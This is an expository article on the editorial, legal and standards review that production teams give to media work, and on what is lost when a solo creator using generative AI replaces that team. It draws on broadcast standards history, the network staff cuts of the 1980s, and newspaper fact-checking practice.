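# Lost review layers when one person with AI replaces a production team

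## What a production team checks besides doing the work

A production team makes a film, a news report, an advertisement or some other work for the public. One person finds the facts, another writes the script, and others film, edit and sell the work, so several people see it before the public does. Any of them may notice that a claim is false or that nobody has paid for the music. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request, now lets one person do most of this labour alone, but that person may not notice problems that a team might have caught.

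A solo creator is one person, sometimes with a helper or a few contractors, who uses AI to do work that used to need a team with several roles. A review layer is a point at which someone other than the maker can stop or change a work before release, so a solo creator who rereads her own script three times has not added one. Broadcasters build some layers on purpose, such as a standards department, which reviews scripts, programmes and advertisements against law, policy and taste. An informal checkpoint is an unplanned layer, such as a colleague who notices a problem, asks a question or refuses to go on. Much of the formal checking is clearance, which means confirming with documents that a work may lawfully use the names, likenesses, music, images and claims in it.

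### One short video, made twice

Suppose a broadcaster orders a five-minute video about a lake where swimmers have fallen ill and residents blame a water company by name. The researcher collects the laboratory results, finds a fourteen-year-old swimmer who will talk, and learns that the residents' most quotable spokesman is suing the company. The writer drafts a line saying that sewage made the girl ill, but weakens it after the researcher tells him the tests showed only that there was sewage in the water. The producer gets signed releases from the girl and a parent, and asks what her classmates will do with the clip.

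The editor trims the company's reply, plays it back and notices that the cut has turned a denial into an admission. A lawyer reads the script and asks which claims the broadcaster could prove in court. The standards reviewer watches the finished cut and checks it against the broadcaster's code, including whether the company got a fair chance to answer and whether the video can be shown when small children are watching. Finally, the distributor, the channel or service that releases the video to the public, checks that the signed releases and the music licence are on file.

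Channel 4, a British broadcaster that commissions its programmes from independent companies, has a similar system of checks. Under the rules in its *Working with Legal & Compliance*, producers promise by contract to obey the law and the Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, and must ask the channel's lawyers for advice "at all relevant points". The lawyers advise on matters including defamation, privacy, copyright, the protection of children and contempt of court (publishing something that could prejudice a trial), but the commissioning editor, who ordered the programme, decides. Hard cases go up through management, as far as the chief executive. Channel 4's *Producers Handbook* also makes the commissioning editor responsible for when a programme is shown and what warnings viewers get, and requires a programme lawyer's advice on both. The commissioning editor therefore judges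 a programme that he or she wanted made, a weakness that referring hard cases upwards only partly remedies. Ofcom can also fine a channel and, in most cases, shorten or revoke its licence.

A solo creator with the same idea can have a chatbot summarise the laboratory results and draft the script, then use other AI programs to generate the lake at dawn, the narration and the music. She can publish that night. Working without a crew removes a few dangers. For example, if she interviews no real child, no child can suffer for it. But a camera operator at the shore would have seen whether the water looked brown that day, and she generated her footage of brown water without anyone going there to look. Nobody else will ask whether the sewage caused the illness, and she may be less likely to ask because she likes the line saying it did.

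A guardrail is a restriction or instruction that makes an AI tool refuse, warn or alter its output. It can serve as a review layer when it blocks something. A woman working alone with AI can also use an AI reviewer, a model she asks to check the work for factual, legal or ethical problems before release. This is weaker than a full review layer because she can ignore its objections and publish anyway.

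In the conventional team, the work and the noticing came in pairs:

| Role | Work | Problem the role could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Finds facts, documents and interviewees | A false or outdated claim; an interviewee with a hidden interest |
| Writer | Turns the research into a script | A sentence that goes further than the evidence |
| Producer | Runs the budget, the schedule and the dealings with contributors | A likeness without consent; danger to a child |
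| Camera and sound crew | Record pictures and sound on location | A staged scene; a frightened or reluctant interviewee |
| Editor | Cuts the material together | A quotation that the cut has distorted; a stranger's face in the background |
| Lawyer | Reads scripts and watches cuts | Defamation, breach of privacy, contempt of court, infringement of copyright |
| Standards reviewer | Compares the work with the broadcaster's code | Unfairness, harm or offence; a showing at the wrong hour |
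| Distributor | Buys, schedules and publishes | Unlicensed music; missing releases or insurance |

Real teams did not divide the work this neatly. In a small company the producer might also write and direct, and a lawyer might see only the scripts that worried somebody. Accountants have a rule, called segregation of duties, that no one person should both carry out an action and approve or check it. An organisation too small to follow the rule uses a compensating control, which is a substitute check such as a later inspection by an outsider. A solo creator is the smallest case, with one person responsible for every row of the table.

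### Three things that go missing

The most obvious loss is the appointed reviewer, the lawyer or standards reviewer whose job is to find fault. A solo creator can replace some of that review by paying a lawyer for an hour, but only if she suspects she needs one. Channel 4 tells its producers that they don't need to know the law in detail, but do need to know enough to recognise a problem and ask. Someone who has never worked near a lawyer may not know even that much.

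The colleague who happens to notice something is harder to replace, because noticing was never anybody's job. The sound recordist hears the girl's mother hesitate before she signs, or the picture researcher recognises a face. Teams got this as a by-product of needing many people, and no one can hire for it separately, since no one knows beforehand what there will be to notice. It may also fade while the team still exists. In *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) worked with ten writers and ten visual designers from the South Korean games industry, through interviews and sessions in which participants designed AI tools for working together. The participants saw real benefits, including less strain in dealing with people from another trade, but worried that AI placed between colleagues would reduce communication and raise reputational risks. The study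 did not measure whether either happens.

A distributor or financier could also improve a film without watching it closely, by insisting on signed releases or on errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims such as defamation or copyright infringement arising from a published work. People collected the documents in the first week because they knew someone would ask for them at the end.

This last loss comes more from publishing without a buyer than from using AI. Neill Blomkamp, who directed *District 9*, made his thirteen-minute short *Nightborne* entirely with AI video. According to The Decoder's *District 9 director Neill Blomkamp releases first short film*, he licensed the faces and voices of 32 real people and had human artists draw the concept art. He plans a full-length feature in the same format, which probably gave him good reason to keep his legal paperwork in order.

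### How alone is a solo creator?

The director Kévin Mendiboure had carried the story of his science-fiction short *Catacombs* for ten years, but thought he couldn't make it because he estimated that the visual effects would cost millions. He told Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, that he made it with AI tools in a month, with 242 hours of work and 3,229 image and video generations. That comes to about eight hours a day with no day off, and one new picture or clip to judge every four and a half minutes. He was also editing the film while he waited for clips to render, which took between eight and eighteen minutes for some of them. The faults he describes catching are mostly faults of craft. For example, the software often broke the 180-degree rule, which keeps the camera on one side of the actors so that they go on facing each other.

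He seems to have worked alone. He names no collaborators, though the account is his own. He built the characters' faces from photographs of himself and his partner and had the rights to use them, so the film had its rights clearance too. Other companies built the video models. He told Dean that directors learn by shooting with teams, making mistakes and getting feedback. Unlike a beginner with the same software, a director with that experience has already heard many objections and can raise some of them himself.

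Another short, *Next Floor*, took its maker three weeks, about 120 hours and almost 1,000 generated images and videos, according to the description van gogh pretzel 1998 posted on the AI video platform Higgsfield. It reinterprets a film of the same name by Denis Villeneuve and Phoebe Greenberg. A broadcaster's lawyer would first ask whether the original's owners had given permission.

Other productions reputed to do without people also used a fair number of them. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* takes its title from a remark by Mikhail Kumarov, the director of Higgsfield's *Hell Grind*. His 95-minute film took fifteen people, fourteen days and $500,000, according to the entertainment site Fortress of Solitude. In *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'* (Seitz, 2026), the actor and producer David Bianchi described a clip of three minutes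 and 38 seconds that cost about $2,500 and took a team of four more than 200 hours. He put the price of a conventional shoot at $1.5 million to $2 million.

Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, China, aims for every employee to be able to make a short drama alone. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes the checks that remain there. A team leader reviews the software's outline before work moves on to dialogue and storyboards, and a separate AI model scores each project on more than ten criteria. One criterion is whether anything might run into content-review problems. The others that Sixth Tone lists concern cliffhangers, emotional pace and the efficient use of scenes, so most of this review serves to protect viewership.

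Nobody seems to have counted how many people use AI to do a whole production team's work. Adobe (2025), which sells AI tools to creative workers, surveyed 16,000 creators and found that 86% used generative AI. In May 2026 it surveyed more than 16,000 again, in eight countries, through the Harris Poll. This survey covered people who publish several times a month and earn money from it, and excluded full-time employees of the traditional creative industries. Of those who had at least tried AI, 75% called it integrated or essential to how they work, according to Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026). AI is clearly common among independent creators, even allowing for Adobe's interest in the result, but the surveys don't separate people who do a whole team's work with it from those who only edit thumbnails.

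### Publishing without reviewers is old

Pamphleteers published without an editor or a standards department, though many needed a printer, who could go to prison for what he printed and so had a motive to read it. Bloggers and the early YouTubers who talked to a camera in a bedroom did not need even a printer. So it would be wrong to measure every solo creator against a broadcaster. If *Catacombs* had needed a crew, Mendiboure would not have made it, so no lawyer lost work on it. Strictly speaking, checks disappear when AI lets a studio such as Qidian make with one person what it used to make with many. When AI adds a film that would not otherwise exist, the public gets one more unreviewed work, but no existing check is lost. Viewers can seldom tell the two cases apart.

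Having a team did not guarantee a proper review either. In February 2025 the BBC showed *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone*, a documentary made by an independent company, Hoyo Films, and narrated by a thirteen-year-old boy. The boy's father was a deputy minister in Gaza's Hamas-run government. Three people at Hoyo knew this but nobody at the BBC did, The National (2025) reported from the BBC's internal review. Peter Johnston, who led the review, put most of the blame on Hoyo, though he did not find that the company had misled the BBC. He also faulted the BBC's team for not being "sufficiently proactive" with its early checks, according to GB News' *BBC Gaza documentary 'breached guidelines' over use of Hamas official's son*.

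Brooker (2025) reports in *BBC wrong to use child narrator for Gaza documentary, review finds* that Johnston thought the whole idea of a child narrator was wrong. Everyone who saw the plan could see that the film would use one. In October, Ofcom concluded that the film had materially misled its viewers, according to a summary by IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law.

The BBC's people seem to have depended on Hoyo for what they knew of the family, so one more reviewer relying on Hoyo's answers would hardly have helped. That would make this a shared failure, in which several reviewers miss an error because they have the same blind spot, source or incentive. The informal checkpoint also failed. Three people knew the fact, but it never reached anyone at the BBC with the power to stop the broadcast.

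### What AI adds

If unreviewed publishing is old and team review was patchy, the case for concern has to rest on what has changed, and one change is volume. In Adobe's 2026 survey, 93% of creators said AI helps them produce faster. Among those who found it harder to stand out than a year before, 53% blamed the quantity of content. 57% of creators said that AI output usually needs moderate or extensive editing before they can share it, so most of them do review the material. But they review it themselves, and faster production gives each of them more to review.

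Polish also used to help viewers judge how far to trust a video, since a shaky picture and a bad microphone suggested that no institution stood behind it. That signal is weakening. Bianchi's $2,500 clip is meant to stand comparison with a shoot costing hundreds of times as much, and Mendiboure expects that audiences may soon be unable to tell an AI film on Netflix from live action. The effect is uneven (Fortress of Solitude called *Hell Grind* lifeless and cheap-looking), but a newcomer can already reach a large public. TMTPost's *AI视频爆发一年*, a Chinese report of October 2026 on a year of AI video, describes a directing student whose first AI short drew nearly 100,000 likes on the social network Xiaohongshu. Advertisers then came to him, at prices of up to 1,000 yuan a second.

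AI widens the range of subjects a creator can cover, which may matter most for review. In Adobe's 2025 survey, 81% of creators said AI helps them make content they otherwise could not, Net Influencer reported. Early YouTubers mostly filmed their own rooms or hobbies and seldom strayed into the areas on Channel 4's list. With AI, a creator can stage a battle, show a politician saying something he never said, or reconstruct a crime while the trial is still going on. The reconstruction could put her in contempt of court without her knowing that the offence exists.

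## How broadcast standards departments worked, and what happened when networks cut them

American television networks kept large standards departments for decades, then cut about half their staff in the second half of the 1980s while still broadcasting a full schedule every evening. The cuts are a useful test of what the reviewers contributed, but a messy one, because cable television and videocassettes were taking viewers from the three big networks (NBC, CBS and ABC) in the same years. That alone could have changed what the networks were willing to show.

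### From a switch to a department

Engineers were the first review layer in American radio. From 1921 they had orders to cut off any performer who used language or raised a subject that the broadcaster thought unsuitable, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Standards and Practices*. Later the networks kept an organist waiting in a spare studio to fill in when a speaker was cut off. In 1932, the story goes, listeners across the country heard organ music after a government spokesman said "damn" while describing progress against the Depression.

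A switch could cut off a speaker only after they had begun to say the wrong thing, so NBC wanted to read the words first. Its Continuity Acceptance Department started work on 1 October 1934 ("continuity" was radio's term for scripted material) and reviewed everything that advertisers submitted for the programmes they sponsored. Besides judging taste, the reviewers looked for slander, invasion of privacy, impersonation, references to real people and misrepresentation, according to *Know Your Company* (1939), an article in the network's magazine, NBC Transmitter. If an advertiser offered listeners a gift, they checked that it matched its description and could not hurt anyone in ordinary use. In June 1939 they cleared 1,636 scripts and 417 short announcements, along with other material. By the early 1950s the department had fourteen people in New York and smaller groups in five other cities,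 according to Radio Age's *They Keep the Standards High*.

NBC's standards department was more than twenty years old when the quiz-show scandals broke. Perebinossoff's claim in *Censorship, Diversity and Consolidation* that the networks created these departments in the 1950s because of the scandals therefore cannot be right for NBC. It may fit ABC better, since Alfred Schneider took charge of standards there in 1960, according to Hamilton College's *The Gatekeeper*, a notice of his memoirs. The scandals most likely enlarged the departments and gave them a new job.

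On the quiz shows of the late 1950s, ordinary people appeared to win fortunes through their own knowledge. Some producers gave contestants the questions and answers beforehand and coached them to pause and pat their brows. Others questioned contestants closely in advance and then wrote questions that would keep the popular ones on the air, according to the US Department of Justice's *Deceptive Practices in Broadcasting Media* (1959). One of the best-known shows, *Twenty-One*, ran on NBC even though the network had a standards department, Continuity Acceptance. Reading a script would probably not have exposed the fraud, because the deception lay in presenting contestants as answering unaided, and a reviewer had to be in the producers' office to see that they weren't.

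Few people had a reason to look for rigging, either, because the sponsor, the producers and the network all gained when a popular contestant stayed. The cosmetics company Revlon sponsored two of the shows, and its executives charted the ratings against the contestants' names and told the producers at weekly meetings whom they wanted to keep. Revlon's net sales rose from $33.6 million in 1954 to $51.6 million in 1955, the year its sponsorship began. The head of CBS said he had known nothing of the rigging until August 1958, more than a year after magazines had begun to question the shows.

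Afterwards one network dropped its big-money quizzes and another set up a system for policing its programmes and staff. Broadcasting reported that, according to a CBS spokesman, the network wanted interview shows to reveal how producers made them, so that each programme would be "exactly what it seems to be". Congress made it an offence to fix a quiz, according to Emory University. Reviewers who had mostly read scripts now had to ask how a programme was made, a question that AI-generated footage raises again.

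### Five chances to object

By 1985 a network's standards department had at least 80 people, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, and they reviewed every episode of every series, first as a script and again as the crew recorded it. *Changing standards*, a Purdue University doctoral thesis based on interviews with current and former network censors, divides their work into five stages: before the script, the script, readings and rehearsals, the taping, and the finished tape.

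Objections raised before anyone had written a script cost the least to address and could change a show the most. In 1970 the producers of *The Mary Tyler Moore Show* wanted their heroine to be divorced. CBS refused, so they made her a single woman instead, and she stayed single for the whole series.

At the script stage, a reviewer might ask for a different word or strike out a whole routine. Dramas about real events needed more review. For *The Final Days*, ABC's 1989 film about the end of Richard Nixon's presidency, the standards staff checked every line against the book the film was based on and books by Nixon and Henry Kissinger. Christine Hikawa, who ran the department's East Coast office, told the television trade magazine Channels (1990) that writers could compress events but had to keep them in order, and that dialogue had to reflect the record where one existed. She said writers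 had more freedom where there was less documentation.

Rehearsals and tapings let the reviewer see what a script couldn't show, such as a costume or a camera angle. Stockton Helffrich, who ran Continuity Acceptance in the 1950s, told the producers of Richard Strauss's opera *Salome* to put the singer in a flesh-coloured leotard for the dance of the seven veils and to have the camera show her neck, so that viewers would know she was wearing something. He otherwise let them stage the dance as they liked. When Steve Allen wanted Elvis Presley on his Sunday show, soon after Presley's hip movements on another programme had drawn a flood of complaints, Helffrich agreed on condition that the cameras showed less of his hips. Both stories come from Gross (1957), a profile reprinted in Radio Age.

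At the last stage the programme was finished, so the reviewer could only make cuts, reschedule it or keep it off the air. Helffrich cut ninety seconds of a Caesarean operation from the hospital drama *Medic* as "pointless realism", despite the producers' loud protests. He pulled five episodes of *Fabian of Scotland Yard* from an early-evening slot when children would be watching, and released four of them for a later hour. He kept the fifth off the air because, he said, it explained a so-called perfect crime too well.

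Helffrich said he would rather tell producers how they could do something than that they couldn't. Most of his rulings came down to changing a camera lens or airing a programme later, and the thesis likewise describes negotiation and collaboration as the censors' normal methods. It also reports that the written standards turned over the years into less stable, spoken guidelines. That probably made the rules easier to bend for a good programme, but it also meant that a department would lose much of its knowledge when staff left.

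### Fifty thousand advertisements a year

Advertisements went through a separate, more mechanical process. NBC's clearance staff screened about 50,000 scripts, storyboards and finished commercials a year, according to *Networks' role in keeping rein on ads* (The Christian Science Monitor, early 1987). Each network had at least five or six full-time editors reviewing ads, and each editor handled some 200 items a week, or about one every twelve minutes in a forty-hour week.

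An advertising agency usually sent the network a script or rough version of a commercial before paying to produce it. An editor checked it against the network's code and asked for evidence of any factual claim. Editors could call on consultants, academics and the network's own researchers. One NBC editor had recently attended a symposium on fish oil because more companies were making health claims for it. In 1985 NBC sent back 8 to 9% of submissions for major revision, wanted more proof for another 14%, and rejected only 0.2% outright, or about a hundred a year.

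Reviewers rejected few submissions but found that nearly a quarter needed more work. An agency executive complained that, with three networks each looking for faults, 90% of his advertisements came back with some comment. That figure seems high, because even if the other two networks had objected as often as NBC, and always to different advertisements, the total would be below 70%. He may have been counting trivial remarks.

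Competitors did some of the checking too. A company that thought a competitor's commercial was false could challenge it, and the network would ask the advertiser for evidence, negotiate over the wording and sometimes drop the commercial. ABC handled 91 such challenges in 1985 and more than twice as many in 1986. The networks often settled them within six weeks, and a lawyer at the agency J. Walter Thompson said that without them he would be in court every other day. Competitors had expert knowledge and a strong motive to find fault, and the network didn't have to pay them. A solo creator selling a product online faces whatever review the platform does, and perhaps a competitor's objection, but no editor who asks to see the evidence first.

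### Why producers gave way

Producers argued with the reviewers constantly but usually had to settle, partly because of the law. An American station needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission, and in 1959 a licence lasted three years at most. The commission could renew the licence only if it found that renewal served the public interest, and the station could not hand its duty to serve the public to anyone else. The Department of Justice noted that the commission rarely took a licence away because the penalty was so severe, but broadcasters still faced the threat.

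The stations were a more practical source of pressure. Networks supplied programmes to affiliates, most of which were separate businesses with their own licences. In May 1939 NBC had 171 stations. It owned ten and had no control over 153 others, which could reject any programme they judged to be against the public interest. NBC explained in its policy book that year that affiliates relied largely on its script reading. Without NBC's reviewers, each of those 153 stations would have had to review scripts itself or broadcast programmes unreviewed.

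Advertisers paid for the programmes, and when one withdrew, the network bore the loss. The network in turn could withhold the producer's money. In 1991 NBC would not pay for an episode of *Quantum Leap* until it had seen a rough cut and was satisfied with the changes it had demanded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Does TV Cross the Line?*.

For about thirty years, an industry code supported the networks' standards departments. The National Association of Broadcasters, a trade body, adopted a television code in the early 1950s, and more than two-thirds of stations signed up to it. It set standards for programmes and advertisements and limited commercial time. The only penalty for breaking it was losing a seal of approval, so enforcement was weak. The association suspended the programme standards in 1976, after a federal judge ruled that the early-evening "family hour" they had created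 violated the First Amendment. In November 1982 it settled an antitrust suit by giving up its limits on commercials, and within months its executive committee recommended closing the bureau that oversaw the advertising code, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Commercials unlimited* reported. The networks kept nearly identical rules of their own. By 1985 their departments were applying these rules without the support of an industry body, and the Federal Trade Commission had largely stopped policing advertisements.

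### The cuts

The networks started cutting soon afterwards, when all three were under financial pressure or had new owners. In May 1986 CBS, which had taken on debt to fight off a takeover, said it might trim the department that checked scripts. A vice president said *Murder, She Wrote* was unlikely to have any problem with language, violence or taste, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CBS Plans to Cut Work Force at Broadcast Unit* (1986). Reviewing such shows less is sensible, provided they are as safe as they look. By January 1987 each network had cut its advertising clearance staff by between 10% and 30%. Matthew Margo, the CBS director in charge, admitted to delays but said the work had not suffered. NBC's president, Robert Wright, said publicly that he was surprised his company still had internal censors.

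In March 1989 Christianity Today (1989) reported that CBS and NBC had eliminated their standards departments, leaving only ABC with one, and had handed the work to the executives in charge of each programme. The first part was wrong. A few months earlier Time's *Where Are the Censors?* had counted nearly thirty reviewers at each of the two networks, and CBS had appointed a new head of its department, Beth Waxman Bressan, in February 1989. Here are the numbers that Time and Channels gave:

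| Network | 1970s peak (Time) | Autumn 1988 (Time) | May 1990 (Channels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 75–80 | 35–40 | about 32 |
| CBS | 75–80 | fewer than 30 | 24 or 31 |
| NBC | 75–80 | fewer than 30 | 15, after a low of four |

Channels put the peak for all three networks together at just over 150 reviewers, well below Time's total, and gave two different figures for CBS in the same article. Some counts may include the people who cleared advertisements while others don't. By any of these counts, the networks lost about half their reviewers or more.

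The second part of the story was largely true. NBC and CBS had made programme executives the first judges of taste. CBS's standards staff followed the first five episodes of a new series, then left it to the show's programme executive. NBC's reviewers still read every script of difficult series such as *L.A. Law*, but relied on programme executives for tame ones such as *The Cosby Show*. Even ABC's reviewers now skipped most rehearsals. Of the five stages, the networks kept script and finished-tape review for new or risky material and dropped much of the review in between.

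None of the departments disappeared, but NBC did reverse course. In the autumn of 1988 it broadcast *Favorite Son*, a political thriller in which a woman lay tied to bedposts in her underwear. Alan Gerson, who had just taken over standards at NBC, told Channels that when he asked his colleagues in California whether the network could show the scene, they said they had already approved it. He called this "not a good decision" and said the scene would not be in the repeat. The uproar helped persuade Wright to increase the number of reviewers from four back to fifteen.

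### What the cuts changed

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the executives who took over standards review. Morgan Gendel oversaw *L.A. Law* for NBC, and his superiors expected him both to urge its producers on and to restrain them. Accountants use segregation of duties to keep such jobs apart. He passed a lovemaking scene that the standards staff later questioned, and he let through the first "goddamn" heard on the network, which caused such an outcry that it was missing from the repeat. "I never previously thought it was my job to make television tamer," he told Channels, and he asked why he should make a producer change something when his own heart wasn't in it. A soap-opera producer told Time that since the censors had stopped watching his show regularly, he had started letting characters say "My God!"

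So the cuts let some things through, though these were hardly disasters. It is much more doubtful that the cuts caused the general loosening of television standards in those years. Time found that most of the bold programmes of autumn 1988 had been reviewed before most of the recent cuts. The networks had also been relaxing their rules for decades. In the 1950s they refused commercials that showed a double bed, and in the 1960s they refused ones for brassieres.

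ABC kept more reviewers than the other networks, though it had also lost about half of its own. It still showed *thirtysomething*, with its frank talk about impotence, and *China Beach*, which had a likeable prostitute among its main characters. ABC's head of press relations conceded that competition from other channels had influenced its standards. This rough comparison suggests that a bigger department wouldn't have kept standards from loosening.

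A standards department's authority seems to have mattered at least as much as its size. John Wells, a producer of *China Beach*, described getting notes from ABC's programming staff about what they wanted and then, a day later, notes from an appalled standards department. After the two sides talked, he said, the answer was usually "Do it." A former standards executive remembered when the chief censors at ABC and NBC would stand up to anyone in Hollywood. At CBS, Bressan said she would not let her department "be the one to just say no." Yet Gerson, with a staff of fifteen at most, stopped *L.A. Law* from showing the top of a woman's buttocks, after an argument in which executives measured the exposed flesh in inches. He prevailed over the head of prime-time programmes because he was willing to argue and his employer let him win.

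Advertisers, meanwhile, pushed networks toward restraint. In May 1989, ABC abruptly dropped two sensational specials from its schedule as pressure groups frightened sponsors away, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Some of the restraint that critics missed returned within a year or two, more because of the sales department than because of new reviewers. I think competition caused most of the change in content, and the cuts caused a small, visible part of it.

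All of this evidence is about sex, swearing and violence, which viewers could see for themselves. Nobody seems to have counted libel suits or false claims before and after the cuts. The networks were careful about both, and in 1990 their reduced staffs still checked every commercial, every children's programme, every original film and the sources of every drama about real people. The cuts therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about the effects of reducing review of routine episodes, but very little about the effects of also dropping legal and factual checks, as a solo creator usually does.

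The Los Angeles Times' *TV & VIDEO* (1989) reported that in July 1989 Alice Henderson, a former vice president of program practices at CBS, set up a consulting company in New York to advise producers on what might be acceptable. A solo creator could hire a similar consultant today and get much the same advice that a CBS producer used to get, but the consultant could not keep the programme off the air.

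### Was it censorship?

Producers had always called the reviewers censors, with good reason. The networks sold audiences to advertisers, and the departments' first purpose was to keep that audience. In 1989 ABC lost $1 million in advertising over an episode of *thirtysomething* that showed two men in bed, and then declined to rerun it. Two years later NBC's sales staff warned Don Bellisario, who created *Quantum Leap*, that an episode about a gay former cadet who considers suicide could cost the network up to a million dollars. NBC said its main concern was the effect of a suicide story on teenagers, but Bellisario did not believe it.

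The charge goes beyond sex. Time reported in the autumn of 1988 that NBC had softened a film about the Korean airliner that the Soviet Union shot down in 1983, because the script accused the US government of a cover-up, and had made a series tone down an argument against the death penalty. An ABC spokesman explained in 1991 that if a story presented homosexuality as acceptable, the network's censors would insist that a character express the opposite view. The networks were still refusing condom advertisements in early 1987, when the US surgeon general was urging them to change their minds because of AIDS. These decisions protected the networks from the more easily offended part of their audience, and often harmed people whom television already left out. They are hard to describe as checks on error.

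Defenders can point to decisions that went the other way. Helffrich had racial prejudice cut from the old *Our Gang* comedies and discouraged crime dramas from giving every gangster an Italian name. The Museum of Broadcast Communications credits the departments with making a national, commercially supported system possible, even though they contributed to its blandness. Advertisers also did not need a standards department to influence programmes. Revlon told quiz producers which contestants it wanted to keep, and NBC's sales staff took their worries directly to Bellisario. Without reviewers, this commercial pressure would have remained, and nobody would have had the job of asking whether a programme was true.

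The objection is strongest against rulings on taste and politics, and weak against requiring advertisers to prove their claims or screenwriters to show where a real person's words came from. The argument has never been settled, partly because one department did all of this work. There were also only three networks, and they tacitly kept to much the same rules, so a producer whom all three turned down had almost nowhere else to go until Fox and cable arrived.

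## How editors, fact-checkers and lawyers review work before publication

Newspapers and magazines don't need a license to publish, so their reviewers can worry less about taste than the networks' reviewers did. They mostly check whether a story is true and whether anyone could sue over it. A big magazine may have six people read an article after the writer finishes it, while a small local paper may have two.

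Suppose a reporter on a local paper drafts this sentence: "Dorothy Quill, the treasurer of St Odo's food bank, stole £12,000 from it to pay for a holiday." The name, the job, the sum, the crime and the motive could each be wrong.

### One accusation, six readers

The editor who assigns the story asks who is alleging the theft. The source is the food bank's former secretary, who has photographs of some bank statements and who lost the treasurer's job to Mrs Quill. The editor also asks what the paper will print if there was no theft. A reporter sent to find out where the money went can still have a story if the explanation is innocent, so they have less reason to conclude that someone stole it than a reporter sent to find a thief.

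Then the reporter and her editor test the sources. *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting*, a guide by Janssen, the head of fact-checking at the German news magazine Der Spiegel, recommends original documents over summaries and sources that are independent of each other. The reporter asks the trustees for the complete statements and talks to two trustees who are not friends of the secretary. She also puts the accusation to Mrs Quill, with every date and sum. Mrs Quill replies that the money repaid a loan she had made to the food bank to buy a freezer, but she has no paperwork.

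A separate person, the fact-checker, goes through the finished draft line by line. Der Spiegel began doing this after an archivist pointed out a serious error in a published article and the publisher, Rudolf Augstein, gruffly told the archivist to check earlier in future. The magazine's fact-checking department grew to about 70 specialists, including physicists, historians and lawyers.

Under Janssen's rules, the checker underlines every verifiable piece of information and marks it as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. She writes corrections in red in the margin and gives a source for each, if possible a better one than the author's. If the author rejects a correction, she marks it "not accepted", which leaves a record of the disagreement. They discuss the changes until they agree on a final version, which she checks again for new mistakes. When time is short, she first checks dates,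 names, job titles and quotations, and whether the text contradicts itself.

This would seriously weaken the sentence about Mrs Quill. She became treasurer in March, but the largest payment, £5,000, left the account in January. That leaves £7,000, paid in April and May. The checker also finds nobody except the secretary who connects the money with a holiday.

Checkers at The New Yorker telephone the people in a story. Canby, then head of the department, compared these calls to "controlled explosions" in his 2002 lecture *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, because it is better for people to get angry before publication than afterwards. The checkers go over the information in a quotation but never read the quotation aloud, because people who dislike how they sound tend to say they meant something else. For Lawrence Wright's article about leaving Scientology, the magazine assigned five checkers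 and sent the church 971 queries. Wright and a team from the magazine then spent eight hours going over the facts with four church lawyers and others, according to Poynter's *New Yorker sent Scientologists 971 fact-checking queries*.

The Journalist's Resource describes the copy desk as checking spelling, grammar, repetition, unclear phrasing, facts and possible legal problems. Copy editors often write the headlines too, and a headline such as "Food bank thief" would undo any caution in the article's wording.

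The lawyer would probably start with the word "stole", which an ordinary reader will take to mean a crime, and ask whether the paper could prove one. In England a publisher that defends a damaging statement as true has to prove it, whereas in the United States a person suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove the statement false. Writing "allegedly stole" gives less protection than people think, because a publisher is usually liable for repeating somebody else's accusation. The lawyer would also ask whether the secretary would give evidence, whether she had any right to photograph the statements, and whether printing details of Mrs Quill's own account would invade her privacy. If the police have charged Mrs Quill, the article might prejudice her trial.

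The trustees and the treasurer now give conflicting accounts, so the editor refers the story to a senior editor, who decides whether to run it and whether to name the treasurer. The published version might read: "St Odo's food bank paid its treasurer £7,000 in April and May. Two trustees say they never approved the payments. The treasurer says they repaid a loan." This version is duller than the earlier one, but it doesn't accuse anyone of a crime that the paper can't prove.

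A careful person working alone could ask all of these questions, but only about her own sentence. Der Spiegel's checkers also help reporters with research. Axel Pult, the department's deputy head, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World's Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010) that he saw no conflict in that, but he thought it would be a problem for anyone to check their own writing. He said the checker is on a team with the author during research, and the relationship becomes more adversarial once checking begins.

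### How many errors does review remove?

The best count comes from a 2008 University of Hamburg thesis, cited by Janssen, which found that Der Spiegel's checkers made 1,153 corrections in a single issue. About 300 of these concerned spelling and style. The rest were 449 mistakes and 400 imprecise passages, and the thesis rated more than 85% of them as relevant or very relevant. Professional journalists had written the articles, and editors had worked on them, before the checkers made these corrections.

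The thesis counted only what the checkers caught. They missed a great deal in the work of Claas Relotius, a star reporter at Der Spiegel who resigned in December 2018. The magazine admitted that he had invented material, according to MediaPost's *'Der Spiegel' Story On Rural America Isn't Fact-Checked, Loaded With Inaccuracies* (2018). Checkers who compare an article with its sources can catch honest mistakes much more easily than invented sources. Der Spiegel also publishes too many articles a day to check them all, and is testing an AI checker to help, according to the Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel*.

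Other researchers have asked people named or quoted in newspaper stories whether the stories were accurate. These sources identified factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories, 52% of Italian ones and 48% of American ones, according to Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*. Most newspapers leave fact-checking to their reporters and editors, so these stories had already gone through ordinary editing. Slate reported that most of the American errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title. Sources who complain of an error may also be mistaken or embarrassed.

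Neither set of figures shows what happens to accuracy when a publication removes a layer. Justin Martin and Ralph Martins came closest, by comparing the corrections that five newspapers printed in the year before and the year after they moved copy editing out of the newsroom. Corrections rose at one paper, fell at another and did not change at three, according to the American Press Institute. But somebody was still copy-editing all five papers, and corrections are a poor measure of errors. Maier, who co-wrote the Swiss and Italian study, reported in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that papers had corrected 23 of 1,220 American stories that their sources had called factually wrong. Only about one source in ten had told the paper about the error, so a newspaper could print many more mistakes after losing its copy desk without running any more corrections.

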